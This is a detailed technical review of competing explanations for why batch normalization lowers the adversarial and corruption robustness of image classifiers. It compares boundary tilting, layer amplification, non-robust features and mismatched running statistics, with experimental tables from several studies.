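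As predicted, changing only the singular values did the least damage on all three datasets. Accuracy, confidence and the margin between classes usually fell more slowly than under the other kinds of noise, and fewer predictions changed. Soleymani and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no table of accuracies. In one of their examples, this noise makes a handwritten 5 look more like an 8, but the network still classifies it as a 5 with high confidence. They present this as robustness, but the network may be too insensitive to this kind of change, which people can see.

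These tests are only loosely connected to the theorem. The rows of the theorem's matrix are the examples in a batch, whereas the tests use the rows of pixels in a single image. A fully connected network receives each image as a single row of numbers, whatever patterns its pixel grid contains. A convolutional BN layer does pool over positions within an image, but its matrix has one row per position and one column per channel, so it also differs from the pixel grid. Soleymani and colleagues also do not state whether the tested networks used batch statistics or running statistics.

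The row and column offsets are a further difficulty. Each adds at most one new pattern, and by Soleymani and colleagues' measures of rank, offsets changed the images far less than pixel noise did and sometimes lowered their rank. Yet they often did serious damage, much as pixel noise did. A defender could reply that the proof needs only one new direction. But then the amount by which noise raises the rank does not predict the harm, and the tilting account predicts much the same result, since changes outside an image's usual patterns lie in directions where the data vary little.

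The comparison with unnormalized networks is more informative. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with BN often kept high accuracy under weak noise, then lost it abruptly once the noise passed a moderate level. Matching networks without BN declined more gradually. This agrees with the noise results on CIFAR-10-C and links the sharp drop to BN. The results do not link the drop to rank, which would require showing that the extra harm from new patterns shrinks when BN is removed. All of these perturbations were random, so the tests do not measure robustness to adversarial attacks.

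### Limiting how much each layer amplifies

In test mode, a convolution and the BN layer after it form one affine map. The map's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. If a network is a plain chain of such maps and ReLU units, the product of their spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's input Lipschitz constant. The amplification view therefore suggests keeping each norm small, a technique known as spectral clipping.

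Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) developed a clipping method called FastClip in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* and found that BN counteracts it. When FastClip held the convolutions in a small network to progressively lower norms, the norm of the BN layer rose. In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, every convolution had a norm of about 1, but some convolutions combined with their BN layers had much larger norms.

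The table gives accuracy in percent for that architecture, under 50-step PGD and an optimization-based attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW).

| Network | MNIST: clean | MNIST: PGD | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped, with BN | 99.4 | 15.3 | 94.8 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| Clipped convolutions, with BN | 99.4 | 47.9 | 95.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Clipped convolutions, without BN | 99.3 | 78.5 | 92.1 | 41.4 | 56.3 |

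On CIFAR-10, clipping the convolutions while keeping BN raised accuracy under PGD by only 2 points. Removing BN as well raised PGD accuracy by another 17 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3. One would expect this if BN's multipliers undo the clipping. But the comparison doesn't include an unclipped network without BN, so it doesn't separate the benefit of clipping from that of removing BN, which improves robustness even without clipping.

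Clipping the BN layers directly reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it fell to between 27% and 86% when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny combined four earlier clipping methods with a limit of 1 on each BN layer. Limiting every layer separately restricts the network more than necessary, because a large multiplier in the BN layer may follow a convolution that shrinks the same channel. FastClip can instead limit the norm of the convolution and BN layer together. The BN norm could then rise to about ten times the target while the combined norm moved towards 1. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny reports that this version kept much higher clean accuracy than direct clipping and was more robust than clipping that ignored BN.

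Raising $c$ is a simpler way to limit BN's multipliers, since no channel's multiplier can exceed $\gamma/\sqrt{c}$. Yang and colleagues found that with $c$ near 1, compared with a typical value of around 0.00001, gradients stopped exploding and very deep networks could be trained. They measured clean accuracy but not robustness.

The most robust BN variant in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (revised in 2026) uses James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls the batch statistics towards a common value. This lowers the total expected error when estimating three or more quantities, and in a BN layer it also reduces the largest multipliers. For example, if three channels have variances of 0.01, 1 and 4, moving each variance a tenth of the way towards their average raises the smallest to 0.18 and cuts its multiplier from 10 to 2.4, while the other two multipliers hardly change.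 The variant's robustness is consistent with the amplification view, but steadier estimates could also improve robustness for other reasons.

However, smaller multipliers may not be enough. Research from 2023 found that normalization gives the internal representations of different images nearly the same length, and that attackers can exploit this uniformity.

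## The view that batch normalization favours non-robust features

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, conjecture that BN shifts a network towards non-robust features, which predict the label on clean images but which a small perturbation can reverse. They argue that BN makes the loss easier to minimize, so the network finds more features that help it classify, and clean accuracy rises. If most of the added features are non-robust, robust accuracy falls at the same time. Other layers that normalize activations should also lower robust accuracy, and in their tests instance, layer and group normalization all did. The conjecture could therefore explain why layer normalization makes networks easier to attack, which neither a tilted decision boundary nor amplification through depth does.

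A made-up example shows how BN can help on clean images and still make a network more vulnerable to attack. Suppose an unnormalized network uses 40 robust and 10 non-robust features, each with one vote for the correct class. With BN, the network uses the same 40 robust features and 30 non-robust ones, so the correct class gets 70 votes on clean images instead of 50. If an attack reverses every non-robust vote, the correct class leads by 30 votes without BN but only 10 with it, because the attack has 20 more votes to reverse.

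### Separating usefulness from robustness

Robust accuracy alone cannot test this idea, because it is low both when a network has learned little and when it has learned a lot that is fragile. Benz and colleagues treat the whole classifier as a set of features and describe it by three properties. Its usefulness is how well it predicts the label, measured by clean accuracy. Its robust usefulness is how well it does so under attack, measured by robust accuracy. Its robustness is meant to be independent of how well it predicts the label. Informally, they compare usefulness to the number of features and robustness to the ratio of robust to non-robust ones. In the made-up count, BN lowers that ratio from 4 to 1.3.

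Nobody can count the features in a real network, so they measure robustness by local input gradient similarity (LIGS). This compares the gradient of the loss at an image $x$ with the gradient at a slightly disturbed copy $x+\nu$:

$$\text{LIGS}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right].$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and a gradient of $(3, 4)$. If the gradient at the disturbed copy is $(4, 3)$, the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 0.96. A gradient of $(4, -3)$ would give a similarity of 0, and $(30, 40)$ would give 1, although the loss is ten times steeper there. LIGS is therefore high where the loss is close to linear around the images, however steep it is. Benz and colleagues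 chose it because earlier theoretical work had linked local linearity to robustness.

Benz and colleagues usually disturbed the input with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, LIGS fell during training and was much lower with BN than without it throughout. It was also lower with BN when they used uniform noise, a one-step attack or PGD instead. Instance, layer and group normalization lowered LIGS as well, on CIFAR-10 and in two ResNets on ImageNet. Under adversarial training, LIGS stayed close to 1. They interpreted the decline in standard training as a growing reliance on non-robust features, which they believed BN strengthens.

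LIGS cannot support that reading, because it measures how quickly the gradient changes direction, and a network can depend heavily on a non-robust feature even if that direction never changes. A linear classifier with logistic loss, for example, has a LIGS of exactly 1, because for a given label its gradient points in the same direction at every image. Both classifiers in the two-feature problem that illustrated boundary tilting therefore have a LIGS of 1, although only the one trained with normalization relied on the fragile feature and failed under attack.

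A defender of this view could answer that in deep networks, unlike linear ones, fragile features and a curved loss occur together. Benz and colleagues offer some support. When they added a term to the training loss that rewarded high LIGS, robust accuracy rose by a large margin and clean accuracy changed little, so local linearity does matter for robustness. But the added term might have raised robust accuracy by smoothing the loss around each image, without changing which features the network used.

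### Data built from one kind of feature

A more direct test is to control the features in the training data. Ilyas and colleagues had built datasets for this purpose. To make a robust dataset, they recorded the activations that each training image produced in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They then altered an unrelated image until it produced the same activations, and gave it the training image's label. Because the starting image was unrelated to the label, the features that predict the label should be those the robust network uses. Standard training on the altered images produced a classifier with fair accuracy under attack.

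To isolate non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each image, added a small perturbation that made a standard network choose that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the images look mislabelled, since a dog may be labelled "ship". Only the perturbation connects each image with its label. Yet a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and obtained 62.0%. Ilyas and colleagues note that robust features can leak into the relabelled data, but that this accounts for only a small amount of test accuracy.

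Benz and colleagues extracted both kinds of data from a ResNet50 and trained ResNet18 networks on them for 150 epochs, with and without BN. On the robust dataset, LIGS stayed above 0.9. On the relabelled data, the network without BN did not learn and ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. The network with BN also stayed at chance for about 25 epochs, then began to learn. Its LIGS rose during those epochs and dropped sharply once accuracy improved. This happened with every random seed they tried. They conclude that BN is essential for learning non-robust features.

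This is the strongest evidence for their view, because the experiment fixes the predictive signal before training begins rather than inferring it afterwards from low robust accuracy. But the signal is also weak, since the visible content of each image is unrelated to its label and the useful part is a perturbation too faint to see. BN generally helps networks train when training is hard, so the result could mean that BN helps with any faint signal, robust or not. Benz and colleagues also list only one learning rate, 0.01, for these runs. An unnormalized network might have learned from the same data with another rate, a longer schedule or a more careful initialization.

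The choice of source network also matters, because perturbations computed on a ResNet50 contain the non-robust features that this particular network uses. The standard ResNet50 has BN layers, so the relabelled data may have contained the kind of features that networks with BN tend to learn. An unnormalized network could fail to learn those features and still rely on other non-robust ones. Benz and colleagues' unnormalized ResNet50 seems to do so, since it lost most of its accuracy under L2 PGD, which would be odd for a network that had learned only robust features. Training both kinds of network on relabelled data built from an unnormalized network would test whether unnormalized networks learn fewer non-robust features or just different ones.

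### Robust features come first

In ordinary photographs, robust and non-robust features indicate the same class, so accuracy cannot show which of them a network has learned. Benz and colleagues therefore made a dataset in which the two kinds of feature indicate different classes. They took images from the robust dataset, which carry the robust features of one class, and added a perturbation towards the class before it in the list. They labelled each image with the class that the perturbation targeted. A training image might look like a deer, contain the non-robust features of a cat and have the label "cat".

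A network can fit these labels in two ways, and its predictions on ordinary test images show which one it has learned. A network that has learned to associate deer shapes with "cat" will classify a real deer as a cat, while one that has learned the non-robust features of cats and deer will classify it as a deer. During training, Benz and colleagues scored every test image against both its true label and the label that the training set pairs with its shape.

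With BN, the network's score for robust features rose to about 80% within a few epochs and then fell sharply, while its score for non-robust features climbed slowly and finally overtook it. Without BN, the network relied on the robust features throughout and ignored the non-robust ones. A dataset made from unaltered photographs instead of the robust images gave similar results. Benz and colleagues conclude that networks learn robust features first, that BN then lets them learn non-robust ones, and that they forget most of the robust ones.

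The results support the claim about the order in which the network learns features better than the claim that it forgets the robust ones. Each test image gets only one answer, and the two scores count different answers as correct, so they cannot add up to more than 100%. Once the score for non-robust features passes 20%, the score for robust features has to drop below its 80% peak, even if the network still detects deer shapes as well as before. The non-robust features may just have more influence on the answer. Training a small classifier on the network's hidden activations would show whether they still carry the robust features.

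The order fits the tilting account closely. In the two-feature problem, the small feature is non-robust by the formal definition. After scaling to unit variance, both features have a correlation of 0.71 with the label. An L2 attack with a budget of 0.2 lowers the large feature's correlation to 0.57 and the small feature's to −2.1. Without normalization, a network learns the small feature far more slowly than the large one, so after limited training it would have learned the robust feature and mostly ignored the other, as the unnormalized ResNet18 did.

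Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar picture by analyzing two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The most accurate classifier measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, so a short step in a low-variance direction counts as a long one. The limit on an L2 attack, however, applies equally in all directions. They prove that vulnerability comes from this mismatch and, for a fixed total variance, is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. In linear problems, then, "tilted towards low-variance directions" and "reliant on non-robust features" can describe the same classifier. The feature account describes what such a classifier has learned, while the tilting account explains how rescaling speeds up the learning.

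The agreement is incomplete. In the two-feature problem, normalization makes both features equally easy to learn from the start, but the real network with BN still learned the robust ones first. Layer normalization also lowers LIGS, and the tilting account does not explain why layer normalization does harm. Training a network with layer normalization on the relabelled data would show whether layer normalization also makes non-robust features learnable.

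### Other design choices and the role of optimization

If many changes to a network or its training moved LIGS as much as BN does, a low value would say little about normalization. Benz and colleagues varied the width and depth of the network, the activation function, weight decay, the initial learning rate and the optimizer. Most had no significant effect:

| Factor | Effect on LIGS |
|---|---|
| Wider network | Slightly higher |
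| Deeper network | Slightly lower |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | No visible difference |
| SELU instead of ReLU | Slightly higher, with lower clean accuracy |
| Stronger weight decay | Higher early in training, slightly lower at the end |
| Higher initial learning rate (such as 0.5) | Higher early in training, lower at the end |
| Adam instead of SGD | Slightly higher |

The small effect of depth counts somewhat against the amplification view, though LIGS ignores the length of the gradient, which that view is mainly about. The weight decay result may be compatible with the MNIST experiments by Galloway and colleagues, even though weight decay raised accuracy under attack by tens of points there. Weight decay was supposed to reduce tilt in those experiments, and LIGS cannot detect tilt in a linear classifier.

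Benz and colleagues also asked whether LIGS falls whenever training becomes more stable. Skip connections stabilize training, but removing them made almost no difference to LIGS in a 20-layer ResNet. In a 56-layer ResNet, removing them made a large difference early in training but little by the end. When they replaced BN with Fixup initialization, clean accuracy was about the same, but LIGS was lower with BN. Both the architecture and clean accuracy were nearly constant in this comparison, so the lower LIGS is not just a by-product of higher accuracy.

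It is less clear how BN makes non-robust features learnable. Benz and colleagues argue that the answer must be closely tied to how BN improves optimization, on which researchers disagree. Ioffe and Szegedy originally proposed that BN reduces internal covariate shift, the drift in a layer's inputs as the layers before it change. A later explanation is that BN smooths the loss, so that gradients stay predictable from one step to the next. Benz and colleagues measured this predictability in a ResNet18 and found that only BN improved it, although all four normalization layers lower LIGS. In a second architecture all four improved it, but BN had a far larger effect than the rest. Smoothing therefore seems unlikely to be the shared cause, and they lean towards covariate shift, though they do not consider the matter settled. They reach this view mainly by elimination. All four layers steady the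 inputs to later layers, so reduced covariate shift is a possible cause, but so are other effects that the four have in common.

### What noise, fog and contrast damage

The corruption results also suggest which features a network uses. On CIFAR-10-C, noise hurt networks with BN more than unnormalized ones, and in Benz and colleagues' VGG16 networks, fog and reduced contrast hurt them less. Adversarial training has the opposite effects. Earlier research found, and Benz and colleagues confirmed with VGG16, that it makes networks much more robust to noise and less robust to fog and reduced contrast. Because adversarially trained networks rely mainly on robust features, Benz and colleagues infer that noise mostly damages non-robust features and that fog and reduced contrast mostly damage robust ones. Networks with BN therefore behave as one would expect if they used more non-robust features.

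Benz and colleagues relate this to the frequencies in an image. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across an image, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Noise mainly disturbs high frequencies, while fog and changes in contrast mainly disturb low ones. Researchers commonly regard non-robust features as high-frequency. Benz and colleagues also cite evidence that networks learn low frequencies before high ones, which matches the order they found for robust and non-robust features. The subtracting filter in the earlier two-pixel example, which BN enlarged, is a simple high-frequency feature.

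Galloway and colleagues describe a similar pattern in terms of texture. Judging by eye, they say that contrast, snow and spatter corruptions leave surface texture visible, while noise destroys texture and leaves shapes and edges. Convolutional networks trained on standard datasets tend to classify by texture, and Galloway and colleagues suggest that BN may strengthen this tendency. Consistent with this, BN improved their WideResNet's performance under reduced contrast, snow (by 2.8 points) and spatter (by 2.3), but it made their VGG8 worse under reduced contrast and spatter (by 2.4). They think that performance on these corruptions tracks clean accuracy, which was highest for the WideResNet. If so, the gains are weak evidence about texture.

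Other corruptions give the frequency reading mixed support. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and on JPEG-compressed images VGG8 scored 2.0 points lower with BN and the WideResNet 4.6 points lower, as the reading predicts. Blur also removes fine detail, but the effect of BN on VGG8 under blur was too small to distinguish from chance, possibly because blur only weakens a high-frequency feature, whereas noise gives it random values that can point to the wrong class. If so, it is still unclear why JPEG compression behaves more like noise.

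The evidence from instance normalization is weaker than it looks, because the layer largely cancels changes in contrast whichever features the network has learned. Benz and colleagues found that networks with instance normalization were unusually robust to reduced contrast, and took this as a sign that they depend least on robust features. But reducing the contrast multiplies every pixel's difference from the mean by the same factor, and a convolution preserves that factor. The layer then divides by the standard deviation for that image, which has shrunk by the same factor, so its output hardly changes. BN does not rescale by each image's own standard deviation in test mode, so the objection does not apply to the BN networks.

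Texture also does not explain every noise result. MNIST digits are plain strokes on an empty background, with almost no texture, but Soleymani and colleagues saw the abrupt collapse of networks with BN under noise most clearly on MNIST. The collapse also occurred when they shifted whole rows or columns of pixels by random amounts. These networks may have used other non-robust features, but the result fits equally well with the idea that BN enlarges any disturbance outside the usual patterns of the data.

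### What transfers between networks

If two networks share features, a change that affects one should affect the other. Benz and colleagues trained VGG16 networks with each type of normalization and extracted features from each, using the dataset construction method described above. They altered images until the source network's activations matched those of an image from another class, then tested whether the other four networks assigned the altered images to that class. The table gives averages over those four networks, in percent.

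| Network | Standard training: others recognize its features | Standard training: it recognizes others' features | Adversarial training: others recognize its features | Adversarial training: it recognizes others' features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 74 | 43 | 80 | 72 |
| Batch | 52 | 56 | 83 | 69 |
| Instance | 37 | 58 | 60 | 72 |
| Layer | 56 | 60 | 73 | 73 |
| Group | 56 | 58 | 64 | 75 |

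After standard training, features from the unnormalized network transferred best. Robust features generally transfer better than non-robust ones, so Benz and colleagues conclude that the normalized networks rely more on non-robust features. The network with BN recognized 75% of the unnormalized network's features, but the unnormalized network recognized only 46% of the BN network's. This asymmetry may be stronger evidence, because one would expect it if BN left the existing features in place and added new ones that the unnormalized network does not use.

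Adversarial training should have removed most non-robust features from all five networks. After it, BN features transferred slightly better than those of the unnormalized network, but features from the networks with instance and group normalization still transferred much less well. Poor transfer can therefore have causes other than non-robust features, and those other causes may also explain some of the gap after standard training.

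Adversarial perturbations show the same ranking. Benz and colleagues computed perturbations on an ImageNet ResNet50 and tested them on five networks of other designs. On average, perturbations from the version with BN fooled these networks 69% of the time, those from the unnormalized version 89%, and those from an adversarially trained ResNet50 97%. Transfer rose steeply over the source network's first training epochs and then declined slowly, which again fits the idea that networks learn robust features first.

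These results seem to conflict with the theory that inspired the experiments. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by shared non-robust features. They trained five architectures on relabelled data made with a ResNet50, and those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet50's adversarial examples. On this theory, a network with more non-robust features might be expected to produce perturbations that transfer better, but perturbations from networks with BN transfer worse. One possible explanation is that robustness is a matter of degree. On this view, a network with BN can be fooled through faint features that are mostly specific to it. A network that ignores the most fragile features can be fooled only through sturdier ones, which most other networks share, so its perturbations transfer better.

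Local linearity could explain the transfer results without reference to features. Where LIGS is low, the gradient changes direction over a short distance, so an attack may follow bends in the loss that are specific to one network. Perturbations from a network with a smoother loss should then transfer better, whatever features it has learned. The transfer results are not enough to choose between the two explanations, because in these experiments BN lowers LIGS and, if Benz and colleagues are right, also changes the features.

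### Features or flaws of a single network

The claim that BN makes networks rely on non-robust features may only restate that BN lowers robust accuracy. In Ilyas and colleagues' framework, any function from images to numbers is a feature, including a classifier's own output score. If that score predicts the label on clean images but not under attack, it is a non-robust feature by definition, so every accurate but vulnerable network relies on one. The claim explains something only if non-robust features can be identified without measuring the network's robust accuracy. The relabelled and conflicting datasets meet that requirement. LIGS does not, because it measures curvature, and the corruption results meet it only if noise selectively damages non-robust features.

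Later work by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also questioned whether non-robust features are as real as the theory implies. They trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets with methods that do not use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise from it. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the accuracy after training on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, robust features retained at least 79% of that accuracy under every method, while non-robust features retained as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the lowest figures were 67% for robust features and 13% for non-robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised training, which uses labels.

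This limits how widely the conclusion of Benz and colleagues applies, but does not refute it. They trained all their networks with labels, and a shortcut can still raise accuracy and create vulnerability. If non-robust features are useful mainly in supervised training, BN may do less harm in networks that learn without labels, but Li and colleagues did not compare networks with and without BN.

Li and colleagues also found that standard training on a robust dataset gives limited robustness. The resulting network kept 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4 levels. Crawford and colleagues similarly report that their network trained on a robust dataset kept 42.2% at 3 levels but only 2.0% at 8, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They trace the gap to non-robust features that reappear when a new network learns from the data. Benz and colleagues' robust dataset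 therefore probably contained some non-robust features, and the LIGS above 0.9 that they measured on it does not show that the network had avoided them.

The more serious challenge is that many adversarial examples may not involve features of the data. Crawford and colleagues distinguish perturbations that manipulate non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one trained network. To tell them apart, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same features, so a perturbation that changes a feature of the data should affect the copies too. If only the attacked network's prediction changes, the perturbation is a bug. They score each successful perturbation by how far it moves the average output of the copies. A score of 1 means that the output moves as far as it would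 between clean images of the two classes, and a score near 0 means that it barely moves.

For a ResNet50 trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.1 depended strongly on the L-infinity budget:

| Budget (levels of 255) | Accuracy under attack | Perturbations scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
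| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The PGD comparisons of networks with and without BN used similarly small budgets, at which a large share of successful attacks may be bugs. The lower accuracy of BN networks under PGD could therefore come from extra blind spots instead of extra non-robust features, or from both.

Crawford and colleagues also found that the loss around bugs has a sharp minimum, while the loss around perturbations that use features is about as curved as around ordinary images. That suggests a different reading of LIGS. A network whose gradient turns quickly may have more blind spots rather than more non-robust features. They also tested sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and the results supported a link between bugs and sharpness. The method raised accuracy at 1 level from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the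 share of perturbations scoring below 0.1 from 64% to 28%. It did not make the features more robust. Manipulating them took an average L2 perturbation of 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

The link to LIGS is indirect because Benz and colleagues measured how the gradient turns around clean images, while Crawford and colleagues examined the loss around images that an attack had already altered. The ensemble score also assumes that copies of a network learn the same features, and Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail where results vary a lot between training runs. Their experiments did not vary BN. Applying the score to matched networks with and without BN, at the budgets where BN is known to lower accuracy, would show whether the additional successful attacks use features that the copies share. If most of them did, this would support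 Benz and colleagues' conjecture without relying on LIGS or on datasets taken from one source network.

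## The view that the stored statistics do not fit perturbed images

Awais and colleagues hypothesize that BN makes networks more vulnerable because its running statistics describe clean training images and do not fit perturbed ones. If an attack shifts the activations that reach a BN layer, their mean and variance no longer match the stored values. The layer then sends badly scaled values to later layers, which were trained on well-scaled ones. The accounts based on tilting, amplification and non-robust features instead concern what a network learns.

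### One channel with the wrong mean and variance

For example, a channel might have a running mean of 4, a running variance of 4, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, with $c$ small enough to ignore. If four clean images have activations of 2, 2, 6 and 6, the layer outputs −1, −1, 1 and 1. A ReLU after it sets the first two outputs to zero and keeps the others, which separates the images into two pairs.

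Now suppose fog raises all four activations and spreads them out, to 5, 5, 11 and 11. With the running statistics, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 3.5. All four pass through the ReLU, and the separation is much less clear. The foggy images have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. If the layer uses these statistics instead, it outputs −1, −1, 1 and 1 again.

The repair works because the fog affected every image in the same way. An attacker, however, computes a separate perturbation for each image and can push activations in opposite directions. If an attack changes the four activations to 4.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 3.5, the mean is still 4, but each pair is now on the opposite side of it. Normalizing with the running statistics gives 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The batch's own standard deviation has shrunk to 0.5, so normalizing with its statistics gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, which makes the error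 four times larger. Fresh statistics can therefore help or harm under attack, depending on how much of the attack's effect is common to the whole batch.

### Replacing the running statistics under attack

To measure the shift, Awais and colleagues passed PGD-perturbed CIFAR-10 images through a trained 20-layer ResNet. In each channel, they compared the mean and variance of the attacked batch with the running statistics. The values did not match, and the mismatches tended to recur in the same channels across batches. But they show the differences only for attacked images, so some of the mismatch might also occur with clean ones.

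Later work disagrees on how large the shift is. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks change the mean or variance of a network's features. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN in Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues studied networks with separate BN layers for clean and adversarial training images and found the gap between the two kinds of image "not very large". They report that the learned scale and shift, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, characterize robustness at test time.

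In their main experiment, Awais and colleagues kept all the learned weights and replaced the running statistics with those of the batch being classified, usually 128 attacked images. The L-infinity bound on the perturbations was 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255, for the ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset and network | Clean: running → batch statistics | Under PGD: running → batch statistics |
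|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet20 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 7.7 → 69.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet20 | 93.7 → 93.6 | 1.5 → 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.1 → 87.2 | 23.1 → 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 93.6 → 89.1 | 29.1 → 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 91.7 → 89.3 | 63.6 → 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.6 → 91.4 | 53.7 → 57.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 68.9 → 58.7 | 7.3 → 18.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 62.7 → 63.5 | 4.4 → 19.0 |

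Batch statistics raised accuracy under all five attacks tested, on every dataset, even where clean accuracy fell. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence for this view, because both results in each pair come from the same weights.

However, Awais and colleagues do not say that they adapted the attacks. An attack on a network that uses batch statistics should compute its gradients through those statistics. If they computed the perturbations with running statistics and then switched to batch statistics, they tested one network with perturbations made for another. This mismatch alone can raise accuracy a great deal, as the transfer tests by Galloway and colleagues showed.

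The attacks used by Awais and colleagues also look weak. Their ResNet20, with ordinary running statistics, kept 23.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 5 levels, while Crawford and colleagues' standard ResNet50 kept 0.7% at 5 levels. The architectures differ, but a gap this large suggests that either the attack was weaker or the budget was in smaller units than it seems.

The size of the improvement is also a problem for the hypothesis. If mismatched statistics were the reason BN lowers robustness, removing the mismatch should restore robustness to roughly that of an unnormalized network. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, Awais and colleagues' unnormalized network kept 29.0% accuracy, while the network with BN and batch statistics kept 46.6%. Something else must account for most of the extra 18 points, and an attack that ignores the batch statistics is an obvious candidate. The unnormalized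 network was also less accurate on clean images, at 82.9%, so the comparison is rough.

In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues report the opposite result. Adversarial robustness fell when they estimated the statistics on adversarial examples. They mention this briefly, without giving figures or describing the attack, so it is hard to tell why the two results differ.

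Attacking only one image in a batch of 128 would help to test this view. The other 127 clean images would keep the batch statistics close to the running statistics, so the mismatch for the attacked image would remain. If switching to batch statistics still raised accuracy by 20 points, the mismatch could not explain the gain.

Awais and colleagues also point to adversarially trained networks, whose running statistics include attacked images. On CIFAR-10, switching to batch statistics raised accuracy under PGD by a relative 102% after standard training but only 31% after adversarial training, as they predicted. But adversarial training also raises the accuracy before the switch, so the same gain in percentage points becomes a smaller relative gain.

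### RobustNorm

Batch statistics are not a practical remedy when images arrive one at a time. In very small test batches, Awais and colleagues found that the accuracy of a network with BN collapsed. They therefore proposed RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range instead of the standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{r^{\,p}}, \qquad r = \max_j x_j - \min_j x_j.$$

The exponent $p$ is set to 0.2 because training converged fastest at that value. For activations of 2, 4, 4 and 10, the mean is 5 and the range is 8. Subtracting the mean and dividing by $8^{0.2}$, which is about 1.52, gives −1.98, −0.66, −0.66 and 3.30 before any learned scale and shift. One version of the method takes both the mean and the range from the test batch. Another uses the running mean and takes only the range from the batch, which works better when the batch is small.

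The table gives accuracy under PGD, in percent. The first four rows are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | BN | RobustNorm, batch mean | RobustNorm, running mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet38 | 20.8 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet50 | 26.3 | 67.5 | 72.1 |
| VGG11 | 62.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| VGG16 | 51.5 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 4.4 | 20.5 | 18.7 |

On ImageNet, RobustNorm lowered clean accuracy by only about 1 point. But the improvements provide little evidence about running statistics. Both ResNets on CIFAR-10 did at least as well with the running mean as with the batch mean, so a mismatched mean cannot have been their main weakness.

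RobustNorm also enlarges weak channels less than BN does, which changes what the network learns. If the activations in one channel are 100 times smaller than those in another, BN enlarges them 100-fold relative to the stronger channel, while RobustNorm enlarges them only 2.5-fold. RobustNorm therefore removes most of the rescaling that causes the vulnerability according to the tilting account. For the version with the running mean, Awais and colleagues report better robustness at $p = 0.05$, where the relative enlargement is only 1.3-fold. This result is easier to explain by reduced rescaling than by better statistics.

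The RobustNorm paper does not state whether the attacks accounted for the method's dependence on the batch. ResNet38 with RobustNorm kept 72.3% accuracy under PGD but only 29.2% under Carlini and Wagner's optimization-based attack, compared with 20.8% and 12.7% with BN. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget, so its results are not directly comparable with PGD's, but the much wider gap with RobustNorm suggests that PGD missed many perturbations that would have worked. The journal version, Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae (2023), *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization*, describes RobustNorm more modestly as "first steps towards a solution".

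### Re-estimating the statistics for corrupted images

The evidence is much stronger for common corruptions. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues re-estimated the BN statistics of trained networks on corrupted images, without using labels or changing any weights. Benz and colleagues did the same in their corruption paper. Both groups had in mind systems that meet the same corruption repeatedly, such as a car driving through fog.

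The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, averaged over corruptions and severity levels. Each set of statistics comes from images with one kind of corruption at one severity. The rows with 32 images come from Benz and colleagues, and the others come from Schneider and colleagues.

| Test set and network | Images used | Running statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet50 | 8 | 39.2 | 48.6 |
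| ImageNet-C, ResNet50 | 32 | 39.2 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet50 | 50,000 | 39.2 | 50.7 |
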